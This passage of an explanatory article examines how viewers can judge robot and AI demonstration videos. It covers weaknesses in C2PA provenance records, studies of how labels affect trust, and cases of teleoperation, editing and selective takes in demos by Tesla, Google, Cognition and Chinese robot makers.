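A false record that passes the check is a more serious problem. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, covering versions 2.2 to 2.4.

In their clearest case, Adam Horshack showed that the Nikon Z6 III would sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have made its signatures worthless. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still displayed the image's signature as valid. Verifieddit, another approved checker, displayed it as invalid, but neither tool reported the revocation.

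The specification caused part of this problem, which viewers who relied on Adobe's tool had no way of detecting. Out of concern for users' privacy, the specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional and allows only one method, an online query about the certificate's status. It forbids published lists of revoked certificates, although Golaszewski and colleagues argue that such lists protect privacy much better. They also argue that the standard cannot meet its security goals unless checkers always look for revoked certificates.

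Records can also contain false details. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored location data in a part of the file that the signature didn't protect, so the researchers could change it without breaking the signature. They could also replace the trusted timestamp, which is supposed to show when someone signed a file. Dates matter for capability footage because claims about progress often depend on when a machine first did something. A company could backdate a recent demonstration and claim to have beaten a rival.

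Genuine records can fail too, even though they are meant to remain valid indefinitely under C2PA's specification. A signed image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. An invalid result on an old robot clip may therefore mean only that its certificate has expired.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. Their tests show what attackers can do but don't measure how often they do it. An ordinary robot clip in a feed is much more likely to have no record than a forged one. Forgery is worth an attacker's effort when a clip could move a company's share price, so a viewer should want other evidence for such a clip.

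C2PA has a programme for checking that products follow its standard, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme relies largely on what companies report about themselves. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. C2PA (2026) counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard, so most of the organisations using it appear not to have put a product through the programme.

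### Which devices and generators sign, and what the law requires

Leica's M11-P was the first camera with built-in credentials. Katz lists Sony, Canon and Google's Pixel 10 phone among those that followed. Apple hasn't committed to the standard, so a genuine clip from an iPhone's own camera will normally have no credentials. Among AI generators, Adobe Firefly and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and Sora attach credentials by default, Google's Gemini also attaches them, and Midjourney doesn't. The Washington Post noted in its 2025 test that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a credential nor a visible logo.

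A device that signs files isn't always secure. Young and colleagues say a conventional camera that works offline cannot give high-confidence results, because its owner can tamper with it. They want manufacturers to keep the signing process in a protected part of the hardware, and checkers to distinguish records made by secure devices from those made by less secure ones.

Laws in the European Union and California now require some of this marking.

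| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU: companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form, and those that use it must label deepfakes |
| 2 August 2026 | California: generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users must embed disclosures and offer a free checking tool |
| 1 January 2027 | California: large platforms must display provenance data that follows a recognised standard and must not remove it |
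| 1 January 2028 | California: phones, cameras and voice recorders must create records by default, though manufacturers may let users switch this off |

Neither law names C2PA as the required method. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out several layers of marking, starting with digitally signed metadata, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

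The 2027 duty will probably matter most to viewers, because it would forbid large platforms from removing records of a file's origin, as all eight platforms in The Washington Post's test did. The free checking tools have started poorly. On 12 August 2026, ten days after California's first duties began, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of them.

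These duties concern where a file came from, so a company can film a remote-controlled robot, attach an accurate camera record and meet every requirement in the table, even if viewers assume the robot is acting on its own.

### What viewers do with labels and credentials

A record helps only people who notice and understand it. For their 2023 paper *Examining the impact of provenance-enabled media on trust and accuracy perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed social media posts to 595 people in the United States and Britain, with and without details of the images' origins. The details often made people doubt deceptive posts, especially when the details revealed that someone had combined several images. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, some people also disbelieved honest posts, because they took a problem with the record as a sign that the post was false. The same could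 happen with genuine robot footage, since ordinary editing and uploading break so many records.

More recent experiments have mostly tested labels on AI images rather than credentials on video. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found in two experiments that labels lowered belief in a post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and in one of them lowered the image's credibility by 0.34. These effects are modest. If ratings follow bell curves, a gap of 0.34 means that someone who saw the label would rate the image as less credible than someone who didn't about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

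Such a test can't show whether people judge better, because lower belief was the right response to every image in it. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), 1,354 participants rated true and false claims, some with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, as intended. They also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and more hesitant to believe true claims with labelled AI images.

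A staged robot recording pairs a false claim with human-made images. If the finding extends to video, labeling synthetic clips in a feed would make staged recordings more convincing, because viewers would take the missing label as support for the caption. Many staged clips come from companies with professional publicity, so this side effect could affect beliefs about AI more than the labeled fakes do.

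Labels also affect trust in synthetic content that lacks them. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reported two experiments in which 11,044 people rated political news posts. When only some of the AI images had labels, the unlabelled content seemed more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, found the same in Germany with Instagram-style posts. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by roughly 0.05.

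It is reasonable to trust unlabelled clips somewhat more, because a missing label is weak evidence that a clip is genuine. How much more depends on the share of synthetic clips that get labels, which few viewers know. A platform that labels 67% of them justifies noticeably more trust in its unlabelled clips than Instagram, which labels 14%, but an unlabelled clip looks the same on both. The measured gain in trust of 0.05 is small, though a feed that labels many posts every day might have a larger effect than a short experiment.

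Researchers have done much less testing of marks of authenticity on genuine images. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a wire-service photograph or a matching AI image. Some saw a credit on the photograph or a label on the AI image. Participants remembered the image's origin poorly, and many believed that the real photograph was synthetic. Those who thought the image was AI-generated rated the outlet about 10 percentage points lower, even when it was a genuine photograph. Labels did little to correct these mistakes, and a small credentials badge would face the same problem.

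A label may also fail to undo a video's influence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments using a fake video of a person apparently admitting guilt. The video still influenced people's judgements of guilt after a specific warning that it was a deepfake, though less strongly. This held even for people who believed the warning. Someone who knows that a clip of a robot pouring tea is synthetic may likewise come away thinking that such robots are closer than they are, though no experiment has tested this with robots.

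There is also little evidence on calibration. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) measured how well people's confidence matched the truth when they saw a "Made with AI" banner or a more detailed display, but it tested 81 people and used text rather than video. An experiment on robot clips would need genuine, synthetic and staged footage, with credentials on only some of it, and a confidence rating for each answer.

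### What credentials offer an honest maker

Most of these failures concern people who want to deceive. They can delete a record, avoid tools that add one or re-film the video from a screen, so credentials will rarely expose them. Defenders of the standard reply that catching forgers isn't its main use. Microsoft's early prototype was designed to let a trusted source, such as a news organisation, prove that its video had reached the audience unchanged. An honest maker has good reason to preserve the record.

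The robotics company can do this easily by filming with a signing camera, keeping the original file and publishing it on its own website, where no platform will remove the record. When commenters call the clip AI-generated, the company can point them to a file that anyone can check. On the invented rates above, a trusted camera record is far stronger evidence than a thousand comments, even if only one genuine clip in fifty has one.

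The reply is sound, but signing puts honest people who can't sign at a disadvantage. Katz expects footage without a record to look less trustworthy as signing spreads. That would count against a visitor who filmed the robot on an iPhone, or a whistleblower who removed the record for safety. Young and colleagues want the industry to help keep people from dismissing such footage.

It is fairest to judge missing content credentials by how easily the source could have signed the footage. Their absence means almost nothing on a visitor's clip, but a company that advertises its signed videos should explain why it can't produce a signed original of the one clip people dispute.

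A signed, uncut original is also more useful to viewers than a signed advertisement because it shows the failed attempts and the real speed, if the company is willing to publish it. A record on the advertisement alone links the company's software to a heavily edited film.

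## What a genuine recording does and does not show

A genuine clip proves that something happened at least once in front of a camera. To judge what the machine can do, a viewer also needs to know the conditions under which it happened. Six questions cover most of them:

1. Who or what was controlling the machine?
2. How fast did the events really happen?
3. Where are the cuts, and what happened between the shots?
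4. How many attempts did the makers need?
5. Was the setting or task new to the system?
6. Who outside the company has repeated the feat?

The order of the questions matters because whether a person controlled the robot affects how to interpret every later answer. If a person steered the robot, a high success rate mostly measures that person's skill.

### Who or what controls the machine

A robot can be pre-programmed, autonomous or teleoperated, according to NeuroLogica Blog's *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), which drew on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki. A pre-programmed robot follows fixed instructions, while an autonomous one chooses its movements from what it senses. All three may look the same in a few seconds of video, and one robot can combine them.

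Tesla's Optimus humanoids poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at the launch of the company's Cybercab robotaxi on 10 October 2024. "Optimus is not a canned video," Elon Musk said that night, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up*. The robots were there in person, but employees elsewhere oversaw many of their interactions with guests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The same people said that the robots walked using AI without outside control. Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, too late to prepare the software.

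Musk did not mention the Tesla robots' human operators on the webcast, though one video shows a robot bartender saying that a human was assisting it. Gene Munster, an investor who attended, later said he had been "fooled". Seeing the robots in person was therefore not enough to tell who was controlling them, and a video of the event would have been no better.

Genuine footage of a teleoperated robot pouring a drink shows that its arms, hands and motors are good enough to pour drinks. It does not show that software can see the glass, plan the movement and correct a mistake. Viewers can easily miss the difference because what they see is the robot's body.

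A robot's movements occasionally reveal its operator's behaviour. In December 2025, an Optimus handing out water in Miami knocked over some bottles, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reported speculation that the robot was copying an operator who was taking off a virtual-reality headset. Tesla did not immediately respond, and nobody outside the company knows what happened. A gesture that serves no purpose for the robot is a reasonable clue that someone is operating it, but a falling robot can also make odd movements without an operator.

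In October 2025 Musk also described the movements in a clip of Optimus practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated", and said that nobody was controlling the Optimus robot that did kung fu at a film premiere that month. Even if both claims are true, the robots could have been performing routines they had learned in advance rather than reacting to their surroundings. A useful test is whether the robot adjusts when something unexpected happens, such as a person moving the object it is reaching for.

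Information from outside a clip is often better evidence of who or what controls a robot than the footage itself. In September 2026 a viral clip showed a person facing a tall humanoid robot in a fight. Ubergizmo's *That Terminator Fight Looks Real, But Autonomy Is The Real Question* (2026) judged the encounter genuine but thought remote operation likely, because REK, a company that stages robot fights, presents its shows as contests between human operators. A visitor to a REK event in June had described robots controlled by gamepads. Ubergizmo acknowledged that this did not prove who controlled the robot in the clip.

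### What makers state about autonomy

Viewers could avoid much of this investigation if makers stated who was in control. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked what ten of the makers' own videos, or their web pages, stated about autonomy.

| Maker | Videos | Statement about autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 3 | Autonomous |
| AGIBOT | 1 | Covers part of the video |
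| Boston Dynamics | 3 | None |
| Unitree | 1 | None |
| UBTECH | 1 | None |
| 1X | 1 | Not checked, because the video had no captions to read |

Half of the videos therefore carried no statement. The article calls them "ten makers' videos", but they come from six companies, two of which supplied six of the ten. It also describes them as the makers' most-watched videos, although only four had passed a million views on YouTube, so the basis for choosing these ten is unclear. A different selection could easily have produced a different share without a statement.

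A missing statement also doesn't mean that a person was steering. Unitree labelled one post "Fully Autonomous" in September but put no such label on the launch of its H2-X robot the following month. Such labels are the makers' own claims, and Token Runner did not test whether any of the robots was autonomous. The count does show that viewers can't assume a maker will disclose who is in control.

1X's footage of its home robot NEO is an example of partial labelling. When The Wall Street Journal tested NEO in October 2025, an operator in another room moved it using a headset and controllers. The reviewer Marques Brownlee, commenting on the Journal's video, said that 1X had labelled the two scenes in its own footage that were not teleoperated, in which NEO answered the door and put away dishes. Bernt Børnich of 1X replied that every action the video presented as AI was "100% autonomous". A viewer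 who noticed the labels could tell which scenes were teleoperated, but someone who saw a reposted excerpt of another chore might not know that the labels existed.

As the Journal explained, companies use human operators partly because recordings of a robot under human control become training data for the software meant to replace the operator. Footage of a teleoperated robot can therefore be an accurate record of training, but it is misleading when the maker presents it as the result of that training.

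### How fast the events happened

Speeding up a video makes a slow robot look practical. It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* describes a five-minute attempt by NEO to load three items into a dishwasher. At ten times normal speed, the attempt would last 30 seconds, and the robot would seem to handle an item every ten seconds instead of every 100. Speeding up also hides hesitation, since an eight-second stop to work out where a cup is would last less than a second at that speed.

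Many makers print the playback speed in a corner of the frame, but a repost can crop it out. Viewers can then estimate the speed from anything in the picture that normally moves at a known rate. People walking in the background are the easiest check. Falling objects are more exact. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, or roughly 14 frames of a video that runs at 30 frames a second. In a clip playing at four times normal speed, it would reach the floor in three or four frames. If a robot works alone and nothing falls, there may be no such clue.

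Viewers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an honest clip because the robot is slow. Gizmodo's *This video of hilariously slow robots putting olive oil in a bag* argued that footage from the company Humanoid showed a real achievement because the robots worked beside a person without teleoperation. It contrasted this with clips of robots dancing or making cocktails, which it compared to a "sizzle reel". An unedited clip of a slow robot can be better evidence of ability than a polished clip of a fast one.

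### Where the cuts are

A cut can hide a pause or a person putting back a dropped object. It can also join events that happened separately, as in Google's best-known AI demonstration.

On 6 December 2023 Google released a video in which a person appeared to chat aloud with its new Gemini model while drawing, holding up objects and doing tricks. Gemini seemed to watch and reply at once. A footnote, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*, disclosed that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity". A reader would reasonably have assumed that the conversation took place, but more slowly.

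It did not. Google had taken still frames from the footage and typed its prompts, as the company confirmed to the BBC. BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* compared several scenes with what Google had done to produce them:

| In the video | What Google did |
|---|---|
| Gemini works out what a rubber duck is made of after hearing it squeak | Showed a still image of the duck, then typed that it squeaked when squeezed |
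| Gemini follows a ball under three moving cups | Told Gemini where the ball was, then showed still images of the swaps |
| Gemini invents a game of guessing countries on a map | Typed the rules of the game and gave examples of right and wrong answers |

Google published much of this itself on the day of the video. In *How it's Made*, the creative director Alexander Chen (2023) set out the prompts and pictures, including two worked examples of cup swaps that Gemini received before it had to solve one alone. Chen also wrote that Gemini did not always solve the puzzle, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes caused it to fail. Viewers who read the post could judge the model fairly well, but those who saw only the video could not tell that the voice they heard was reading out typed prompts.

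A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the prompts and outputs were real and that the company had made the video to show the range of Gemini's abilities and inspire developers. That defence is accurate in that the model did recognise the duck and the cups. But the demonstration also implied that Gemini could follow live video, understand speech and reply without delay, and it offered no evidence of these abilities.

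The National Advertising Division, which monitors advertising in the United States, later opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video. According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024), Google agreed to remove the video from search results and keep it available alongside the explanatory post. The division did not rule on whether the video was misleading.

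In robot footage, cuts often show as small jumps in the scene, such as a towel at a slightly different angle, a shadow that has moved, or a change in the number of plates on the table. In a screen recording, a clock in the corner or the times beside messages may skip forward. The Gemini video would have passed these checks because its footage of hands and objects was continuous within each scene. It gave a false impression of how the replies were connected to the footage. For a software demonstration, it therefore helps to ask exactly what input the system received, and in what form.

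### How many attempts it took

A company that films many attempts and publishes one success can make an unreliable robot look dependable. If a robot succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a robot succeeds 20% of the time, the chance that ten takes all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so the chance of at least one successful take is about 89%.

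| Success rate on each try | Chance of a good clip from 1 take | From 10 takes | From 50 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A film crew that records enough takes can get a convincing clip from a robot that fails 19 times in 20. Real takes are not fully independent, though. If a gripper is too small for a mug, every take will fail, but engineers usually fix something between takes, which raises the odds of a later success.

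A recording of a success is weaker evidence of reliability when the company chose it from several attempts. Suppose a viewer thinks a robot's success rate is equally likely to be 90% or 20%. If the company announces a single attempt in advance and the robot succeeds, that success is 4.5 times as likely at the higher rate (0.9 / 0.2), so the viewer should be 82% sure that the rate is 90%. If the company instead publishes the best of ten takes, a success is only about 1.12 times as likely at the higher rate (1 / 0.893), so the viewer should be 53% sure, even if the footage is identical.

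Several successes in a row without a cut are much harder to get by picking the best take. A robot with a 20% success rate completes three in a row 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so it has only an 8% chance of at least one perfect run in ten tries. A robot with a 90% success rate would almost certainly manage one. A long, uncut recording is therefore better evidence of reliability than a montage of successes, because the montage may contain the only good take of each task.

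Unused attempts leave almost no trace in a finished clip, so viewers usually learn about them only if someone involved describes the filming. In Tesla's case, this took about five years. In 2016 the company published a video of a Model X driving through California streets and parking. The caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Musk tweeted that there was "no human input at all".

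In 2021 The New York Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that Tesla had mapped the route in advance and that a car had crashed during the shoot. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, was the first employee to confirm how the company made the video. Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), a Reuters report, describes his testimony in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the same case in which Tesla questioned recordings of Musk's own statements. He testified that the car used a 3D map of a route chosen in advance, that drivers took control during test runs, and that a test car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself. The video also showed the car stopping at red lights and setting off at green ones, which the system that customers had could not do.

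Elluswamy said the video's purpose "was to portray what was possible to build into the system". Musk and Tesla did not respond to Reuters. A company may reasonably film a prototype, but the caption did not identify the car as a prototype, and a viewer would have taken the video as evidence about the cars Tesla was selling.

Selection matters even more for video generators, because producing another take requires so little effort. In March 2024 OpenAI showcased *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head, which the Toronto group shy kids had made with OpenAI's Sora generator. The next month, Patrick Cederberg of shy kids told the visual-effects site fxguide that the group had generated roughly 300 times as much footage as it used. Its members had also corrected shots by hand, for example by removing faces that Sora had drawn on the balloon. Viewers who saw only the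 film could easily have credited Sora with the work of the people who chose and repaired its shots.

### Whether the setting or task was new

A machine can work reliably in the place where its makers prepared it and fail in a similar place. Tesla's mapped route is one form of preparation. A robotics company can also train a robot for weeks in one kitchen, with one set of plates and the dishwasher in one position, then film it there. The robot does load the dishwasher, but viewers will tend to imagine it doing so in their own homes.

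A humanoid robot's shape encourages viewers to assume it can do more than the recording shows. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has warned that a robot's appearance makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is, and TechRadar's *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks* applied his warning to humanoids in August 2026. Someone who sees a person load a dishwasher can safely assume that the same person could also clear the table, but that assumption isn't safe for a robot trained on one task.

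Comparing several clips sometimes reveals preparation. The same kitchen may appear in every video, objects may start from the same spots, or tape on the floor may mark where the robot should stand. If the robot succeeds after a change the makers did not control, such as a visitor choosing which object it picks up, that is good evidence that the skill is not confined to one arrangement.

In September 2026, Figure reported testing its Helix 2.5 software in 30 homes that its robot had never seen, according to Token Runner. The robot succeeded 56% of the time when the software had been pretrained on videos of people, and 9% of the time without that pretraining. Figure did not adjust the software for individual homes, and it counted a try as a failure whenever a person had to step in for safety.

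Even the weaker version could have produced an impressive video. If it had tried one task in each of the 30 homes, with a 9% chance of success each time, it would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The company could have filmed that success and truthfully captioned it "our robot does chores in a home it has never seen".

In a recording of a software agent, choosing the task is equivalent to preparing the kitchen. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it called "the first AI software engineer". The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs* quoted the company's claim that Devin had "even completed real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelance work. Cognition's launch material included a screen recording of one such job.

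About a month later the software developer Carl Brown published a video disputing the claim, and the client who had posted the job followed with another. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* summarised the objections. The client had asked for detailed instructions for running existing AI models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the opening sentence of the request, without the part describing what the client wanted, and told it to "figure it out". Devin also appeared to find and fix a bug in the client's project, but it had written the faulty file itself. Devin took many hours, whereas Brown needed about 30 minutes to do what the client had asked for.

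The AI researcher Devansh added that Cognition seemed to have searched for a suitable job, because the words "road damage" were visible in the search box. 80 Level included no response from Cognition in its article, but noted that companies often choose favourable examples for promotional videos.

The recording was still evidence that Devin could write code, run it and correct its own errors over a long session, a notable ability in early 2024. The false impression came from the word "completed", and viewers had to read the original job advert to discover this. A screen recording of an agent is therefore much more useful when it shows the full request along with the result, so that viewers can check whether the agent did what the client asked.

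### Who else has repeated the feat

An outside test can expose several of these problems at once, because the tester chooses the task, sees every attempt and knows who is in control. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) describes how staff at the research lab Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks, including new projects, research and changes to existing code. Devin succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations* reported that outside researchers could not replicate the results of Cognition's demonstration.

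With only 20 tasks, a success rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%, and the tasks the testers chose may have been unusually hard or easy for Devin. The result also applies to the product as it was around the start of 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. But for anyone deciding then whether to trust Devin with a job, the test was more informative than the launch video, even though the video was a genuine recording of a long and partly successful session.

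Software is easier to test than robots. Chen's post gave the prompts behind the Gemini video, so developers could try them as soon as Google opened the model to the public. Few people can borrow a humanoid robot, and those who do may test it under the company's supervision. The Wall Street Journal's test of NEO was still useful because the reporter asked what was controlling the robot and published the slow, awkward attempts that an advertisement would leave out.

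If nobody outside the company has repeated a feat, that may just be because it is new. The lack of replication becomes more suspicious with time, especially if the company sells the machine but does not let reviewers use it for the task in the video.

### What measured success rates leave out

A genuine clip shows that a system succeeded, but not how many times it tried. Published success rates account for the number of tries, so they are much better evidence than clips, though each still depends on what the company or tester counted.

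Figure reported in November 2025 that its Figure 02 robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 metal parts. No company could get such totals by selecting a few good takes. However, to judge how reliably the robots worked, a viewer would also need to know how many parts they dropped or misplaced and how often a person stepped in. The robots also repeated a single task in one factory, so the totals are poor evidence of how they would perform in a kitchen.

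In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?", a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. An outside firm set the tasks and counted the failures, which removes the problem of selective filming. Allowing for chance alone, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 70%.

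Models with very different abilities could also have similar averages. A model that succeeds about 61% of the time on every task would score nearly the same as one that always succeeds on six tasks and almost never on the other four. Someone who wants a robot for one task needs the score for that task. Because the robot was simulated, the result also doesn't account for the worn joints, slippery objects and faulty sensors that affect physical robots.

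When Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, also in November 2026, it reported a 96% success rate for a humanoid robot picking and packing car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. A lucky take could not explain a rate that high. But the figure comes from the robot model's maker and describes a proof of concept, not routine production. The percentage alone also doesn't show how many attempts it is based on, how long each one took, or whether people reset the parts after a failure.

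Whether 96% is good enough depends on the job. A robot with that success rate would handle 50 parts without an error only about 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰). If it handled 500 parts in a shift, a person would have to deal with about 20 failures. That might be acceptable where a worker stands nearby, but not where a dropped part stops the line.

Going from a good success rate to a dependable product can take many years. A roboticist told Scientific American that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but that the roboticist could not buy a ride in one until 2024. The roboticist had still shortened a forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, because even a demonstration of useful work in a human space had become plausible much sooner than expected.

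## Disputed robot clips and what settled them

Few people who doubt a robot video can inspect the robot, so they depend on further evidence from the maker, a fact-checker or the clip's creator. In four of the eight cases below, viewers doubted real machines, and in the other four they took a fake for a real machine or event.

| Clip | What some viewers wrongly believed | Cue | Evidence against that belief | Time until the evidence appeared | Doubt afterwards |
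|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPeng's IRON walks on a stage, 5 November 2025 | It was a person in a suit | Humanlike walk, "ears" under the fabric | XPeng opened its back on video and cut its leg open on stage | About a day | Some said the performer had a prosthetic leg |
| UBTECH's Walker S2 robots march in formation, 12 November 2025 | Only the front robot was real | Reflections on the robots' heads | Photographs, an uncut drone video, later sales figures | Days for the photographs, under three weeks for the video | The best-known accuser was unconvinced |
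| EngineAI's T800 does martial arts, 3 December 2025 | It was computer graphics | Speed and smoothness | Behind-the-scenes footage, then a video of the robot kicking the chief executive | One day, then two more | Suspicion of remote control |
| Unitree's robots do kung fu at a televised gala, 16 February 2026 | It was computer graphics | Unitree's robots had looked slow a month earlier | Live broadcast with human performers, further material from Unitree | Same day | Some viewers still doubted it |
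| "Robot soldiers" practise shooting, 17 February 2026 | It was a real Chinese exercise | Resemblance to a real Unitree model | The first upload, which carried an AI label, and impossible events in the picture | Two days | None about the clip itself |
| Qualia's humanoid washes dishes, 9 June 2026 | It was a working robot | Realistic kitchen scene, the company's caption | The founder's admission | Two days at most | How Qualia made the figure |
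| A race at the Humanoid Robot Games, August 2026 | It was a real race | The real Games in Beijing that week | The uploader's admission | About a week at most | None reported |
| Corridor's combat robot, October 2019 | It was a real military robot | Resemblance to real robots | The makers' own before-and-after video | A few days | People still believed the clip in 2023 |

These clips became news because people disputed them, so they don't show how common either error is. If viewers wrongly doubted one genuine robot clip in a hundred and believed half of all fakes, reporters would still find a few striking examples of each error. The table cannot include fakes that fooled everyone or genuine clips that viewers accepted without comment.

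### Genuine machines that people doubted

XPeng, a Chinese electric-car maker, unveiled its IRON humanoid at an event in Guangzhou. newmobility.news' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* reported that people in the hall murmured that it was a woman in a suit, and that one online commenter claimed to "literally see her ears through the fabric". The suspicion had a precedent, since Tesla had introduced its humanoid project in 2021 with a dancer in a bodysuit.

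The next morning XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, released a video of the robot's inner workings. KMJournal described a video in which he unzips IRON's back and says that people standing nearby can hear its cooling fans and that its hands are too small to fit over a person's. That evening the company powered up IRON at another live event and cut open the covering of one leg. City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot* reported that XPeng had decided to do this only an hour beforehand. The cut exposed metal rods and joint motors, and IRON then walked across the stage again.

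Some viewers replied that the suit held a person with a prosthetic leg, according to Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot*. A commenter on New Atlas' *Insanely lifelike robot cut open to prove it's not a human* (2025) asked why XPeng had not removed the fabric from the head. Notebookcheck reported that XPeng later released a video of the robot stripped to its metal skeleton.

On 31 January 2026, IRON lost its balance in front of a crowd at a shopping mall in Shenzhen and fell on its face. XPeng's vice-president said the fall had eased suspicion that IRON was a human performer, according to TechNode (2026). Stuff (2026), which had no stake in the company, also thought the fall made it much more certain that IRON was a machine. A performer could have fallen on purpose, but XPeng had little reason to stage an embarrassing failure.

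XPeng had a large financial interest in convincing people. Its Hong Kong shares rose nearly 9% the day after the launch, although it had also announced robotaxis and flying vehicles. JPMorgan estimated that the humanoid business could add up to $24 billion in value by 2027 (Jungco, 2025, *XPENG Cuts Open Its Lifelike IRON Robot on Stage*). The dispute also brought the company publicity, so XPeng may not have minded it.

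A week after IRON's debut, the Shenzhen company UBTECH posted a video of hundreds of its Walker S2 industrial robots turning their heads in unison and marching into shipping containers. Brett Adcock, who runs the rival American robot maker Figure, wrote on 14 November, "The bot in front is real - everything behind it is fake." He argued that the ceiling lights reflected in one robot's head were a sign of computer graphics. Asia Business Daily's *Flawless Like a Military Drill* reported that he also found the robots at the back suspiciously blurred.

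The detail Adcock named is about as likely to appear in genuine footage as in synthetic footage, because a glossy head would reflect the rows of lamps in a real warehouse too, and distant robots lose detail in any compressed video. Adcock knows robots well and, unlike most accusers, named a detail that anyone could check, but he also had a commercial reason to doubt that a competitor had built hundreds of humanoids.

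UBTECH first released photographs of employees standing among the robots, then a video filmed by drone. The video was a single uncut take in real time with the original sound, as Global Times' *Doubts on China's robotics strength* (2025) reported on 2 December. Adcock remained unconvinced, according to Ngo's *'It is fake'* (2025).

The company's sales were stronger evidence. UBTECH (2025) announced on 17 November that it had begun delivering a first batch of several hundred Walker S2 robots. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, published at the end of March 2026, reported production and delivery on the scale of 1,000 units, and 820.6 million yuan of revenue from full-size humanoids. *China's Ubtech Pops After Posting 23-Fold Leap in Annual Humanoid Robot Sales* (Dou, 2026) reported that the company sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025. They brought in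 another 590.3 million yuan in the first half of 2026 (UBTECH, *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, 2026).

These figures counter Adcock's objection, which was about whether so many robots existed, but they don't authenticate the video. A company with several hundred robots in a warehouse has little reason to fake them in a video. How useful the robots were is a separate question. UBTECH said in January 2026 that Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

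EngineAI, another Shenzhen company, tried to prevent such a dispute by labeling its video of the T800 robot kicking, spinning and breaking doors "no speed up, no AIGC, no CGI" (AIGC means AI-generated content). Viewers still suspected computer graphics because the robot moved so quickly and fluidly, according to *Chinese humanoid robot's martial-arts demo sparks skepticism* (Thao, 2025). They were right to give the label little weight, since a faked video could carry the same one.

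The next day EngineAI released footage of the robot performing the moves in the studio and outdoors. Two days later it posted a video of the T800 kicking the company's chief executive, Zhao Tongyang, to the floor while he wore heavy padding. EngineAI had a product to sell, with prices starting at 180,000 yuan (about $25,500). The new footage addressed the claim that the robot's moves were computer-generated, but it couldn't show who was controlling the robot. Landymore (2025), in *Video Shows Robot Attacking CEO*, thought it was reasonable to suspect remote control in such stunts because robot companies so often exaggerate.

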